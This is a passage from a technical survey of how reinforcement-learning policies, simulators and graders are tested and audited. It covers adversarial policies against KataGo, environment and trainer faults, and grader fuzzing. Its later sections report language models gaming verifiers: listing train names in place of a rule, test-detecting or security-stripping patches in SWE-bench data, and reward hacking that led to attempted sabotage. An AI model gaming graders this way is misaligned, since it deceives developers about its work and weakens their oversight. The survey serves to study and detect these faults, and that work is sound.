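| Random | 8,026 | 1.8% | 157 | 6.6% | 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz | 11,945 | 3.3% | 291 | 15.2% | 2.0 |
| QDFuzz | 7,330 | 5.6% | 195 | 9.0% | 4.2 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 97 | 1.3% | 77 | 3.8% | 8.4 |

Random testing beat four of the five fuzzers on BipedalWalker because selecting its tests takes no time. Guidance helped more on CARLA, which has far more variables, although results varied widely between repetitions. MDPFuzz found the most crashes on CARLA, but they fell into the fewest groups. The methods found crashes from almost entirely different starting states, so running several methods is better than running the best one for longer.

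All four shares for BipedalWalker come from the same policy, and only the share from random testing estimates how often it fails. A search that finds no failures is also hard to interpret. According to *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), engineers consider a system safe if a finite search finds no failure or if its estimated failure probability is low enough. The first criterion is much weaker. In the time MDPFuzz took to find 11,945 crashes, SeqDivFuzz found 97, so SeqDivFuzz might have found none on a stronger policy.

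### Stress testing and importance sampling

Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to train a second policy that causes failures. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes using this method on prototypes of ACAS X, the family of aircraft systems that includes ACAS Xu, to find the most likely near mid-air collisions. The tests of ACAS Xu showed that random simulation rarely produces these events.

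Warner and colleagues used the method on the truck planner. At each step, the adversary chose the noise in the truck's estimate of the other vehicle's position. Its reward was higher for more probable noise, with a penalty if the episode ended without a collision. After 1,000 training episodes, it caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 test episodes. Most of these collisions followed one pattern and needed very improbable noise. Another method, which repeatedly trained a generative model on the noise that brought the vehicles closest together, caused only nine collisions in 300 episodes, but with far more probable noise. Warner and colleagues set the noise to the most that a sensor specification would allow rather than measuring it on a real sensor, so the collisions are evidence about the specification, not about any particular truck.

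Importance sampling can turn a biased search into an estimate of the failure rate. The tester draws disturbances x from a distribution q that makes failures common, then weights each failure by how much rarer it is under the intended distribution p:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) · Σ fail(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where fail(x) is 1 if the run fails and 0 otherwise. Take the cart on the edge route, with a simulated slip chance of 0.0001 per move. If the tester raises this to 0.1, about 65% of the 10-move runs end in a fall. A fall on the first move gets a weight of 0.0001/0.1 = 0.001, and later falls get slightly more. The weighted average comes to 0.001, the correct answer for this simulator. About 70 runs give a typical error of 10%, whereas plain simulation needs about 100,000. The method corrects for the search but not for errors in the simulator.

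The estimate can also be badly wrong if q rarely or never produces some type of failure. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) tries to reduce this weakness, and *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with a guarantee that holds for a finite number of samples. Subset simulation is an alternative that splits a rare failure into a chain of more common events. If one run in ten comes within 10 metres of another car, one in ten of those comes within 2 metres, and one in ten of those collides, the collision rate is 0.001. Practitioners quoted in *From Research to Practice* (2026) use such techniques to test driving systems, but find them difficult when scenarios have many variables.

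### Searching where a model checker found nothing

In *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration*, Le, Shefin and colleagues (2025) combine model checking with a search for failures. They group the states in recorded runs into a small graph and check it with the model checker Storm. If Storm finds no violation, the recordings may have missed the dangerous states, so the search starts from the states with the highest estimated risk and moves towards situations that are rare in the recordings.

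They compared the two stages by running both on every task. Storm found between 5 and 11 violations per task, while the search found 94 in a maze and 86 in a navigation task, with a budget of 100 episodes each. They then added a shield that switches to a cautious policy when the risk is high. With the shield, Storm found no violations in either task, but the search still found 63 in the maze and 57 in the navigation task. Finding no violations in a graph built from incomplete recordings is therefore weak evidence of safety.

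The counts also need some caution because a "violation" is a learned risk score above a threshold, not an observed crash. The search also alters states during a run, so the policy might never reach some of the altered states. Le and colleagues prove that the method is unlikely to miss a violation, but the proof assumes that every unsafe run either appears in the graph or starts in a state flagged as high-risk. Incomplete recordings cannot ensure this.

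### Trained adversaries in Go

In a game, the opponent is part of the environment, and a trained opponent can search for weaknesses. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attack on KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The adversary trained against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned to lure it into forming a ring of stones, then capture the ring. The adversary won 97% of games against a 2022 version of KataGo playing well above human level. One of the researchers learned the strategy and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. Simulation error cannot explain these losses, because the simulator only has to implement the rules of Go, and it does so exactly.

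KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from the attack to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others by training new adversaries:

- **Adding known attack positions.** The December 2023 network resisted the original adversary, but a new one won 91% of games with a different trick, using 6% as much computing power as the network's own training. Against the May 2024 network, another adversary won 56% of games even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.
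- **Nine rounds of attack and defence.** The final network beat nearly all the earlier attacks. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% as much computing power, won 81% of games when the network examined 512 positions per move.
- **A different type of network.** A professional-level program built on a transformer was also vulnerable to the ring attack.

The defences made attacks harder, especially when KataGo searched for longer, but as of mid-2024 none had stopped newly trained adversaries. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because a program that trains only against itself may never meet the positions that expose its mistake. KataGo's record against ordinary opponents accurately reflected its strength against them, but an adversary chooses positions outside the distribution found in those games. Defenders who test only against known attacks will therefore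 overestimate how robust a policy is.

### Finding the cause of a failure

A failure in simulation may be the fault of the policy, the simulator or the property, and each needs a different repair.

| Cause | Evidence for it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Another policy succeeds from the same start | Retrain it or restrict its actions, then test again |
| Simulator | The real system could not start or move that way | Correct the simulator, then retrain and repeat the tests |
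| Property | People who watch the run see nothing wrong | Rewrite the property and check old runs against it |

Kang and colleagues counted a failure only if a second, independently trained policy succeeded in the same situation. This removes impossible situations, but it also removes hard ones in which both policies fail. Since both policies run in the same simulator, the check cannot show that the situation would arise in reality.

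Sometimes the situation is realistic, but the policy can no longer avoid failure. Warner and colleagues classed four of the nine collisions as unavoidable, because stopping in time would have required more braking than the truck could deliver, and attributed the other five to the planner. However, the required braking exceeded the truck's limit only 0.23 seconds before impact on average, so a planner that reacted earlier might have avoided some of the four as well. Similarly, one rule extracted from the failures STARLA found describes a cart near the right edge of the track with the pole leaning steeply to the right. By then the policy can save the pole only by driving off the track, so the mistake came earlier.

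The property being tested can be wrong even when its name sounds clear. In the CARLA tests, a "crash" included any run in which the car did not reach its destination within 200 steps. A run in which the car waited safely in traffic could therefore count as a crash, and retraining on such runs might teach the car to hurry.

Even when the policy is at fault, retraining on its failures may not help. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned the BipedalWalker policy on the crashes that each fuzzer found. After they trained it on CureFuzz's crashes, random testing found 48% more crashes than before. Training on SeqDivFuzz's crashes gave the most consistent improvement, and every method then found fewer crashes. Yet this policy still failed in 1.6% of 1,000 separate random tests, the same rate as before fine-tuning, and most of these failures were in tests it had previously passed. A repaired policy therefore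 needs new random tests as well as a replay of the old failures.

### Using policies to find bugs in the environment

Developers can also train a policy to test a game or simulator by rewarding it for reaching states that should be impossible, such as a position inside a wall. A high reward then indicates a bug in the environment. This method deliberately searches for faults like the reward fault that the boat in CoastRunners exposed by accident.

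Suppose a simulator contains a weight on a frictionless spring. Euler's method, a simple way to calculate the weight's motion, multiplies the energy by 1 + (ωδ)² at each step, where ω is the spring's natural frequency in radians per second and δ is the time step. With ω = 5 and δ = 0.02 seconds, the energy grows by 1% per step and almost triples in two seconds. A tester could reveal this error by rewarding a policy for any energy gained beyond the work done by its motors, because the policy would learn to let the spring bounce. A robot trained to jump in the same simulator might also learn to use the extra energy, and testers would then mistake its high score for skill.

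## Experiments with faulty environments

Engineers can look for faults in an environment by testing its code before training. Researchers can also insert faults deliberately, train a policy and measure how much the faults harm it. These experiments help identify which faults matter and which checks can find them.

### Testing the code before training

The simplest tests cover the interface. Gymnasium's check_env, for example, confirms that an environment follows the library's conventions. These tests miss many faults. Gou and Lu (2026) point out in *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning* that a check for missing or out-of-range numbers would pass a value that is merely out of date or rounded.

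A second kind of test uses invariants, which are statements that must hold in every run. In *Silent Reward and Environment Defects in EV Charging Simulation Benchmarks*, Moumni, Alaoui and Kiouach (2026) audited their own simulator, in which a policy assigns electric cars to charging stations in two Moroccan cities. They found five defects that raised no error and produced plausible results, and wrote invariants that would expose these defects.

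| Defect | Effect | Invariant |
|---|---|---|
| Station failures and policies drew on the same random number generator | Policies with the same seed met different station failures | Same seed, same events for every policy |
| The code scaled a distance twice | One reward term shrank to at most a ten-thousandth of its intended size | A known input gives a term within a stated range |
| The code counted a rejected car again every second | One setting averaged 9,402 rejections per episode with 75 cars | One rejected car adds one to the count |
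| Four documented inputs never reached the network | The network had 13 inputs instead of 17 | Documentation, state and network agree on the number |
| A limit on the reward stayed on when its switch was off | A comparison of old and new rewards used the wrong old reward | The "off" setting reproduces the old reward exactly |

When Moumni and colleagues later applied their checklist to a new version of the simulator, they found two more defects. One kept fully charged cars at their stations, so the stations never emptied. The checklist did not cover three other defects, including one that made a run configured for a single traffic period include all three periods. The checklist comes from one project, so its success there is weak evidence of how many faults it would find elsewhere.

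A developer can test the whole environment at once by writing a simple scripted policy, working out what it should score, and comparing that with its actual score. For the cart beside the drop, a script that takes the detour should score exactly −14, and one that takes the edge should average about −11 in the simulator. A different score would point to a bug, but the expected score would not prove that the simulator matches the real floor. Scripts that should fail are also useful, like the keyword heuristic that exposed the leak in gpu-train-debug.

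Gou and Lu tested the code that logs episodes in an environment where the correct values are known in advance. Step t gives a reward of t and the fifth step ends the episode, so every episode has a length of 5 and a return of 15. In one of its modes for restarting episodes, Gymnasium 1.3 logged a length of 4 and a return of 14 for four of six episodes, because it dropped the first step of every episode except the first in each environment. Version 1.4 fixed the bug.

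### Testing the grader

Testing a grader means checking at least that it rejects the starting state, accepts a correct result and rejects near misses. *RoMA* (Hu, Diao and colleagues, 2026) applied all three tests to 5,000 simulated tasks for robot arms. The coding agent GPT-6 Astra wrote each task as a program containing the starting scene, the instructions, a solved scene, the grader and, in most cases, some near misses. If the task is to swap a lemon and a tomato, for example, a near miss might be a scene in which only one of them has moved.

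The agent could run these tests while it worked, and each run produced a report. In 12.9% of the reports, the grader had rejected the solved scene, accepted a near miss or passed the starting state. The agent revised 20.1% of the environments after such a report. Left uncorrected, these faults would have affected training, because the grader also selected the supervised examples and set the reinforcement learning reward.

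In the end, 99.9% of the environments met all three conditions, but only 86.1% included a near miss. The rest met the third condition automatically, so a grader that accepted any scene in which the lemon had moved could have passed in those environments. The same agent wrote the grader and its tests, so if it misunderstood a task, both could contain the same mistake.

### Finding and repairing faults in generated websites

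A task can also be impossible, so that even a perfect policy fails. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, used a language model to generate 500 websites, including shops and banks, for training web agents. Only 48.6% of the original tasks could be completed. On one shopping site, the task was to buy a wireless mouse for under $30. The mouse cost $24.99 on one page and $34.99 on another, the "Add to cart" button added nothing to the cart, and no button could place an order.

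To measure how well automatic checks find such defects, Zhang and colleagues labelled 1,286 defects by hand in 80 of the generated websites. Fixed rules, such as checking that every link leads to an existing page, had a precision of 96.1%, so nearly every defect they reported was real. Their recall was only 39.4%, so they missed most defects. A single language model had 78.4% precision and 66.7% recall. The full method combines rules with four specialised language-model checkers that pass related problems to one another for re-examination. It had 91.5% precision and 87.2% recall.

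| Type of defect | Example | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic | A field refers to a missing database entry | 97.4% | 93.1% |
| Structural | A page lacks a required menu | 91.2% | 86.7% |
| Semantic | A price field contains "TBD" | 88.6% | 84.2% |
| Consistency | Two pages give different prices | 90.4% | 85.5% |
| Feasibility | No sequence of actions completes the task | 87.8% | 91.6% |
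| Marker | A button has the wrong rule for updating the database | 92.3% | 88.9% |

After repairs, 94.8% of the tasks could be completed according to the method's own checker, and 92.9% according to a separately written one. When Zhang and colleagues made repairs using only the fixed rules, the number of defects fell, but people's success rate on the tasks also fell, from 36.9% to 27.2%.

They then put individual defects back into repaired websites and trained a small policy on each version. Semantic defects were the most common in the original websites but usually did modest harm. Defects that made a task impossible did the most harm, because the policy was penalised no matter what it did. In a separate test, they left out the feasibility checker during repairs, and the trained policy's success rate fell from 58.7% to 38.5%.

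The repairs also helped on websites from outside the project. On WebShop, an existing shopping benchmark, a policy trained on the unrepaired sites succeeded 29.6% of the time, while one trained on the repaired sites succeeded 37.2% of the time. The full method, which also rewards partial progress, raised this to 43.8%.

### Faults between the environment and the trainer

An environment can be correct while the data passing between it and the training program is wrong. Gou and Lu built PlugRL, which runs the two as separate programs that exchange messages, and used it to test which checks detect such faults. They trained policies with PPO on four simulated control tasks: balancing a pendulum (Pendulum), running (HalfCheetah), hopping (Hopper) and pushing an object with a robot arm (Pusher).

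They injected 21 faults into the messages on three of the tasks and 23 on Hopper. Some replaced an observation, action or reward with zero, an old value or a value from another copy of the environment. Others rounded a number, skipped a step, or invented, omitted or mislabelled the end of an episode. Each fault affected a single value, 1% of values or every value, with two further levels on Pendulum. They ran each version with three random seeds, which gave 900 faulty runs. Two more faults affected only the trainer's log.

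Gou and Lu first tried two checks that use the learning curve, the record of rewards during training. One required the reward to rise by a fixed amount. The other compared the final reward with those of ten fault-free runs and flagged the run if it was more than three standard deviations from their average. When a fault affected only some of the values, the first check caught at most 10% of runs on any task, and the second at most 21%. Even when every value was wrong, the first check missed more than half of the runs.

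| Task | Caught by the first check when every value was wrong | Typical change in final reward from one wrong value | Standard deviation between fault-free seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 43% | 15 | 11 |
| HalfCheetah | 35% | 85 | 146 |
| Hopper | 48% | 197 | 259 |
| Pusher | 33% | 0.7 | 1.9 |

The last two columns show that changing the random seed alters the final reward about as much as a small fault does, so an engineer cannot use the reward curve to distinguish them.

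Next, Gou and Lu ran all 1,060 final policies, including those from fault-free runs, for 50 episodes each in a clean environment. Of the 728 faulty runs that had passed both curve checks, five, all on Pendulum, produced policies that scored more than three standard deviations below the fault-free average. Another 106 runs produced policies below that line, all of which had failed a curve check. The curve checks therefore caught 106 of the 111 runs with clearly worse policies, although they missed most of the faults.

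On these tasks, a fault that did not show in the curves seldom ruined the policy. But in 888 of the 900 faulty runs, the final network differed from the one that the same seed produced without the fault. Faults in the rewards also made the logs wrong. With every reward replaced by zero, the Pendulum log showed a return of 0, the best possible score, while the policies actually scored between −1,196 and −1,639. If such a fault affected only one of two algorithms in a comparison, a researcher could mistake its effect for a difference between the algorithms.

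The most reliable check was a step ledger. The environment side and the trainer's side each record every observation, action and result they send or receive, and a program compares the two records step by step. Gou and Lu kept ledgers for 585 faulty runs on Pendulum, Hopper and Pusher. The comparison caught all 585 faults and located the first wrong value in each run. It raised no false alarms in 81 runs without such a fault, and on Pendulum it added a median of 3% to training time.

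The perfect detection rate follows from the definition, since Gou and Lu count something as a boundary fault only if the two sides' records differ. The low overhead and the absence of false alarms are more informative. A ledger also works without a fault-free run for comparison. When the environment ran on a laptop and the trainer on a workstation, the ledger found all 21 faults that changed a single value. Comparing the final networks would not have worked there, because even a fault-free run gave a different network across the two machines.

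A ledger cannot detect a fault inside the environment. In CoastRunners, both sides would have recorded the same points for circling in the lagoon, and with the cart, both would have recorded the same safe trip along the edge. A ledger also cannot detect mistakes in the trainer's log, which can only be found with a separate count of episodes kept at the environment. On a real robot, the recording code may only be able to record what the robot's control software reports, so errors in that software would go undetected.

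Similar faults have occurred in widely used libraries. One version of Tianshou dropped rewards earned while an opponent was moving, and one version of PettingZoo turned continuous actions into whole numbers. The experiments covered only one training algorithm and four simulated tasks with frequent rewards. Gou and Lu caution that undetected faults may do more damage when rewards are rare, tasks are long or the policy works from images.

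### Fuzzing a grader

A grader can also reward the wrong behaviour when every message arrives intact. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies fuzzing to graders instead of policies. A program generates many wrong answers and gives each one to the grader under test and to a stricter grader. An answer that only the grader under test accepts is a possible exploit.

Ray deliberately wrote faulty graders for arithmetic, short programs and tool calls (structured requests for software to do something, such as schedule an event). The graders accepted 83% of the wrong arithmetic answers, 56% of the wrong programs and 87% of the wrong tool calls. Adding checks to the tool-call grader one at a time showed which mattered most.

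| Check added | Wrong calls still accepted, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Required fields are present | 437 |
| Tool name is correct | 374 |
| Values are correct | 187 |
| No extra fields | 124 |
| No repeated fields | 62 |
| No text around the message | 0 |

The faulty grader for programs accepted printed text as proof of a correct result. Requiring the function to return the right value cut the wrong programs accepted from 55 to 26 out of 100, and hidden tests reduced that to zero. These figures depend on which wrong answers the fuzzer generates, so they do not predict how often a language model would exploit the same faults. Ray also tested jsonschema, an existing tool for checking structured messages, on 80 wrong tool calls. It failed to read any of them, so the fact that it accepted none does not show whether it can tell right calls from wrong ones.

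Simple search found the exploits quickly. Ray used a program that repeatedly selected and altered the answer templates with the highest rewards. With the faulty arithmetic grader, its answers earned an average reward of 0.967, but only 15.4% were correct by the stricter grader. In another test, random search found an exploit within two tries in 94 of 100 trials. The search chose from a fixed pool of templates that already contained the exploits, whereas a language model has to come up with the exploits itself.

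### Language models that learn the shortcut

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied puzzles in which a language model must write a rule that separates eastbound trains from westbound ones. The model receives descriptions of the trains and their directions, and might write "a train goes east if it has a red car". The grader checks only whether the rule labels those trains correctly, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name, without finding any pattern.

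To detect this, Helff and colleagues changed the names of the trains and cars and graded the same answer again. A list of names fails this second test, while a real rule, such as one about red cars, still passes. GPT-5 models and Olmo 3, which had been through reinforcement learning with automatic graders, took the shortcut on some puzzles. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, which had not been trained this way, never took it. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison alone does not show that the training caused the behavior.

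Helff and colleagues provide better evidence from a controlled experiment, in which they trained two copies of the same base model with different graders. With the original grader, a gap opened partway through training between the reward and the score under changed names, and it kept growing. With a grader that changed the names, the gap stayed near zero. The experiment covers only one kind of puzzle, but it isolates the grader as the cause.

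Shortcuts were much more common on hard puzzles. Together, the models took 40 in the ten easier levels and 458 in the ten harder ones. GPT-5 mini's shortcuts also increased with reasoning effort, from 0 at low effort to 32 at medium and 84 at high. Some answers embedded the list in what looked like a general rule, so a quick reading might have missed the shortcut.

Learning to reward hack can also affect a model's behaviour on other tasks. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat graders, then trained it in the company's production coding environments. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave elsewhere, including by attempting sabotage. Because the researchers told the model how to cheat, the study is better evidence about the consequences of reward hacking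 than about how often a model would discover it alone.

### A faulty grader that did little measurable harm

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, found a much smaller effect from the existing faults in MBPP, a public set of short Python exercises. MBPP has about three tests per exercise, and many wrong programs pass them. An extended version, MBPP+, adds about 105 tests per exercise. Zhang trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 250 exercises, using the original tests as the grader in one set of runs and only the added tests in the other. Zhang kept everything else the same and fixed the main analysis in advance.

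After 400 training steps, the models trained with the better grader scored only 0.20 percentage points higher on 292 new exercises, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.74. Zhang had decided beforehand that a loss below 1.5 points would count as small. The original grader inflated the reward by 8.37 points during training, but this had no clear effect on the models' ability on new exercises.

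The difference was small, but training improved the models by less than three points on the new exercises, so there was little improvement for a faulty grader to reduce. Zhang also examined all 2,821 programs that had earned a reward from the original tests but failed the added ones, and confirmed that 47.57% were wrong. Many of the others failed because of problems with the added tests.

The wrong programs made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference too small to count as an increase. The untrained model already made most of the same characteristic mistakes. Two other models, with 1 billion and 1.3 billion parameters, gave similar results, but larger models or longer training might give different ones.

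### Why some faults are learned and others are not

Random errors are the least dangerous. Suppose a grader wrongly accepts a fraction a of wrong answers and wrongly rejects a fraction b of right ones, making a fresh random choice each time. A right answer then earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a, so the advantage of being right is

1 − a − b.

If both error rates are 15%, the advantage of right answers falls from 1 to 0.7. The reward is noisier, but on average right answers still earn more than wrong ones, and no wrong answer earns more than another. Zhang cites experiments by Plesner and colleagues in which random errors of up to 15% did little damage.

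A systematic fault accepts the same wrong answer every time, so that answer gets the same reward as a right one. The effect on training depends partly on how often the policy produces each. In a simplified account, training raises the probability of all accepted answers by the same factor until rejected answers disappear. The invented figures below show the result for two tasks.

| | Right | Wrong but accepted | Rejected |
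|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task, before training | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| Easy task, after training | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| Hard task, before training | 0.1% | 1% | 98.9% |
| Hard task, after training | 9% | 91% | 0% |

The ratio of right to wrong answers stays the same in both tasks. On the easy task, most accepted answers are right from the start, so training mainly improves the policy. On the hard task, the policy finds the shortcut ten times as often as the solution and comes to rely mostly on the shortcut.

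This helps explain why the experiments' results differ. In Zhang's, right and wrong programs that passed the tests earned the same reward, so the reward did little to favour the wrong ones, except when every passing program in a batch of attempts at one exercise was wrong. This happened in 11.9% of the batches that had any passing program. The mistakes also varied from program to program, so there was no single trick to learn. In the train puzzles, by contrast, the trick of listing names works on every puzzle, and a real rule is hard to find on the difficult ones.

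A fault is even more dangerous if exploiting it earns more reward than an honest answer. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes experiments in which a model with about 1 billion parameters earned a hidden bonus for using a particular word. In one set, the model wrote stories about an ancient forest. The table shows how often each word appeared before training and how many training steps it took to appear in half of the stories.

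| Word | Share of stories before training | Steps to reach half |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 |

"Tuesday" had reached 47.7% by step 100 and was still rising. A low starting frequency delayed the exploit but did not prevent it. The starting figures for the rarest words are rough. All the percentages are multiples of 1/640, which suggests that "Tuesday" initially appeared in only one of 640 sample stories.

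The model also adopted the hidden word faster when the intended task was harder. In another set of experiments, the model had to follow several writing rules, and the hidden word was "silver". When the model earned the ordinary reward only by following every rule, which it almost never did, "silver" reached half of the answers in 38 steps. When the reward was an average over seven rules, so that the model could improve gradually, this took 77 steps. Prime Intellect gives one figure per setting, so small differences between settings may be chance, but this pattern matches the increase in shortcuts on hard train puzzles.

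Developers can estimate the risk before training by sampling answers from the model and grading them with both the original tests and added ones. Zhang took 16 samples per exercise and measured how many of those that passed the original tests failed the added ones. This measure was a good predictor of which exercises would reward wrong programs during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80 (1 would be a perfect match).

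Such a sample can easily miss a rare exploit. If an exploit appears in 0.16% of answers, as "Tuesday" did, 16 samples have about a 2.5% chance of including it. Showing with 95% confidence that its frequency is below 0.16% would take about 1,900 samples, none containing the exploit. The "Tuesday" run generated 12,800 stories, so the word would have appeared about 20 times even if the model had learned nothing. A stricter grader should therefore also check some of the rewarded answers during training, when a rewarded exploit becomes more common and easier to find.

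## Audits of environments in use

Controlled experiments show how a known fault affects training, but not how many faults commonly used environments contain. Several groups audited such environments in 2026. Most chose coding tasks, where an auditor can rerun the grader on any answer.

### How a coding environment works

Many coding environments follow the format of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks that OpenAI released in 2024. Each task comes from an issue (a bug report or feature request) that the developers of an open-source Python project have already resolved. The language model receives the issue and the repository (the project's files) as it stood before the fix, then submits a patch (a set of changes to the code).

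OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the benchmark's grader, which runs two groups of tests that the model does not see. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and should pass once a patch fixes the issue. Tests in the second group already pass on the old code and check that the patch has not broken anything else. A patch must pass every test in both groups. The developers' own patch serves as the reference solution.

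Such a grader can accept wrong patches, because the tests cover only part of what the issue requires, or reject correct ones, because the tests include requirements the issue doesn't mention. In a benchmark, which measures finished models, accepting wrong patches raises scores and rejecting correct ones lowers them. In a training environment, the same errors reward wrong patches and penalise correct ones, though the effect on what a model learned varied widely in the experiments with faulty graders.

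Training sets such as SWE-Gym, R2E-Gym and SWE-smith use the same format as the benchmarks. An audit of a benchmark therefore shows which kinds of fault to expect in them, but not how common those faults are, because different people built the tasks and screened them differently. A model attempts each task many times during training, which gives it more chances to find a rare exploit.

### Wrong patches that pass the tests

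Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, attacked 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified in four steps:

1. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, acted as the attacker. It saw the issue, the tests that a fix must make pass and the first 30 lines of the reference solution. It then wrote up to three patches per task that were meant to pass without solving the issue.
2. Rajan ran the 127 patches in which the attacker had expressed enough confidence. Of these, 25 passed, on 14 tasks.
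3. A comparison of the text removed five patches that were the reference solution apart from spacing or a trivial rewording. Three tasks had no other passing patch.
4. For the other 20 patches, a second model wrote scripts that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs. Rajan ran each script on the patch and on the reference solution. The results differed for 18 patches, and all 11 remaining tasks had at least one of them.

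By this measure, 11 of the 49 tasks (22.4%) were hackable. Some patches were blatant hacks. One checked which function had called it and behaved correctly only inside two particular tests. Another returned the text "memoryview" regardless of its input.

Rajan repeated the attack using a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, three times with the excerpt from the reference solution and three times without it. The table gives the averages for that model.

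| Attacker | Tasks that accepted a patch unlike the reference | Tasks where the difference showed on a case the issue states |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4, with excerpt | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5, with excerpt | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Sonnet 5.5, without excerpt | 32.0% | 10.2% |

Every row used the same tests, so the rate of hackable tasks depends on the attacker as well as the tests. The rate means little unless the auditor names the attacker. A policy in training would normally see neither the tests nor the reference solution. The 49 tasks also come from only two of the benchmark's 12 repositories.

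The middle column probably overstates the problem, because a patch that differs from the reference may be a valid alternative. A person read all 25 of Sonnet 4's passing patches and found clear hacks on 8 of the 49 tasks (16.3%). Nobody checked the stronger attacker's patches this way.

The comparison with the reference solution also kept the audit from counting correct fixes as exploits. Without the excerpt, 28 of Sonnet 5.5's 91 passing patches were the correct fix. When a bug needs only a line or two of code, repairing it is often the shortest way to pass the tests.

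### Wrong patches in training data

Rajan then examined patches that had already served as training data. SWE-smith released 5,016 recorded attempts that had been used to train a coding model, SWE-agent-LM-32B. Each attempt had been kept because its patch passed the tests, so the tests served as a reward. Rajan took 873 of these patches, one per task, whose text differed from the reference solution, and ran each alongside the reference.

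Of the 873 patches, 530 behaved differently from the reference on some input, and 169 (19.4%) did so on a case the issue describes. A language model reviewed the 169 and judged 60 (6.9% of the 873) wrong, 91 harmless and 18 unclear. One of the wrong patches removed security checks from a login service. Another detected the random seeds the tests used and returned stored answers.

A second model, which did not see the first model's verdicts, agreed on 56 of the 60 and called 32 others wrong. The rate is therefore 6.4% if both models must call a case wrong and 10.5% if either is enough. No person labelled any of these cases, and the two models came from the same family, so they may make the same mistakes.

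The same procedure gave lower rates elsewhere. In R2E-Gym's training data, the first model judged 5.4% of 485 patches wrong. In Open-SWE-Traces, which NVIDIA released in October 2026, the figure was 2.3% of 384. Rajan describes the 2.3% as a lower bound.

Auditors disagree far more about how often benchmarks accept wrong work. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 4,487 passing attempts on five coding benchmarks. For each attempt, an AI agent listed the requirements in the task description and wrote tests for any that the patch seemed to violate. The agent kept only tests that the reference solution passed, and a second agent rejected any test that checked for anything the description didn't require. Of the audited attempts, 34.4% failed at least one of the remaining tests. Counting them as failures cut the overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%.

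On DeepSWE, one of the five benchmarks, TestJack refuted 43.5% of passing attempts, whereas Rajan confirmed only 0.9% of 1,344 passing patches as wrong. The two audits used different models and attempts, but Rajan's intermediate figures suggest that screening also contributed to the gap. About 40% of the 1,344 patches gave a different answer from the reference on a requirement stated in the instructions, which is close to TestJack's share. Only 12 patches remained after two models screened these differences and a stricter model review followed.

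Running the code can show that two programs behave differently, but someone still has to decide whether the difference is an error. One DeepSWE attempt cut the end off a compressed file, making it unreadable, because the test checked only that the file was shorter. Few people would call that correct. Another attempt failed only when a program assigned a reversed list to itself, and reviewers could reasonably disagree about how much that matters.

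### Correct patches that fail the tests

An attacker looks for wrong answers that pass, so attacks do not reveal correct answers that fail. OpenAI looked for these among 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks:

- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on details of one particular implementation. One task asks for a Python tool to read type hints, but its tests import a function called get_annotation, a name the issue never mentions. A correct patch that uses any other name fails.
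- In 18.8%, the tests checked extra behaviour. The developers of one mathematics library had fixed three issues in a single patch, and the task described only one of them, but the tests covered all three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

OpenAI chose tasks that were hard for its model, and unfair tests are one reason a task can be hard, so the 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. The faulty tasks it found make up about 16% of the 500, and it did not audit the 362 tasks outside its selection in this way.

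Unfair tests also favour models that remember the original fix. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one task required a parameter called edit_only, which the issue did not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled the parameter from a later release of the software. A model can therefore raise its score on such tasks without becoming a better programmer. In training, tests like these would reward guessing or remembering the expected names.

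OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with 731 public tasks. In July it withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher investigated each one and found 200 broken, while panels of five engineers found 249 broken.

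Some tests in SWE-bench Pro could reject correct solutions because they were too strict or checked requirements that the instructions omitted. Others were too weak and could accept incorrect solutions. The engineers named weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents did so in 4.1%.

### Answers within the agent's reach

Even a perfect set of tests cannot show whether the model worked out a fix or copied it. Copying is easy in coding tasks because the fix is already public. It may be on the project's website, or in the repository's git history (the record of every change) if whoever built the task left later changes in the sandbox.

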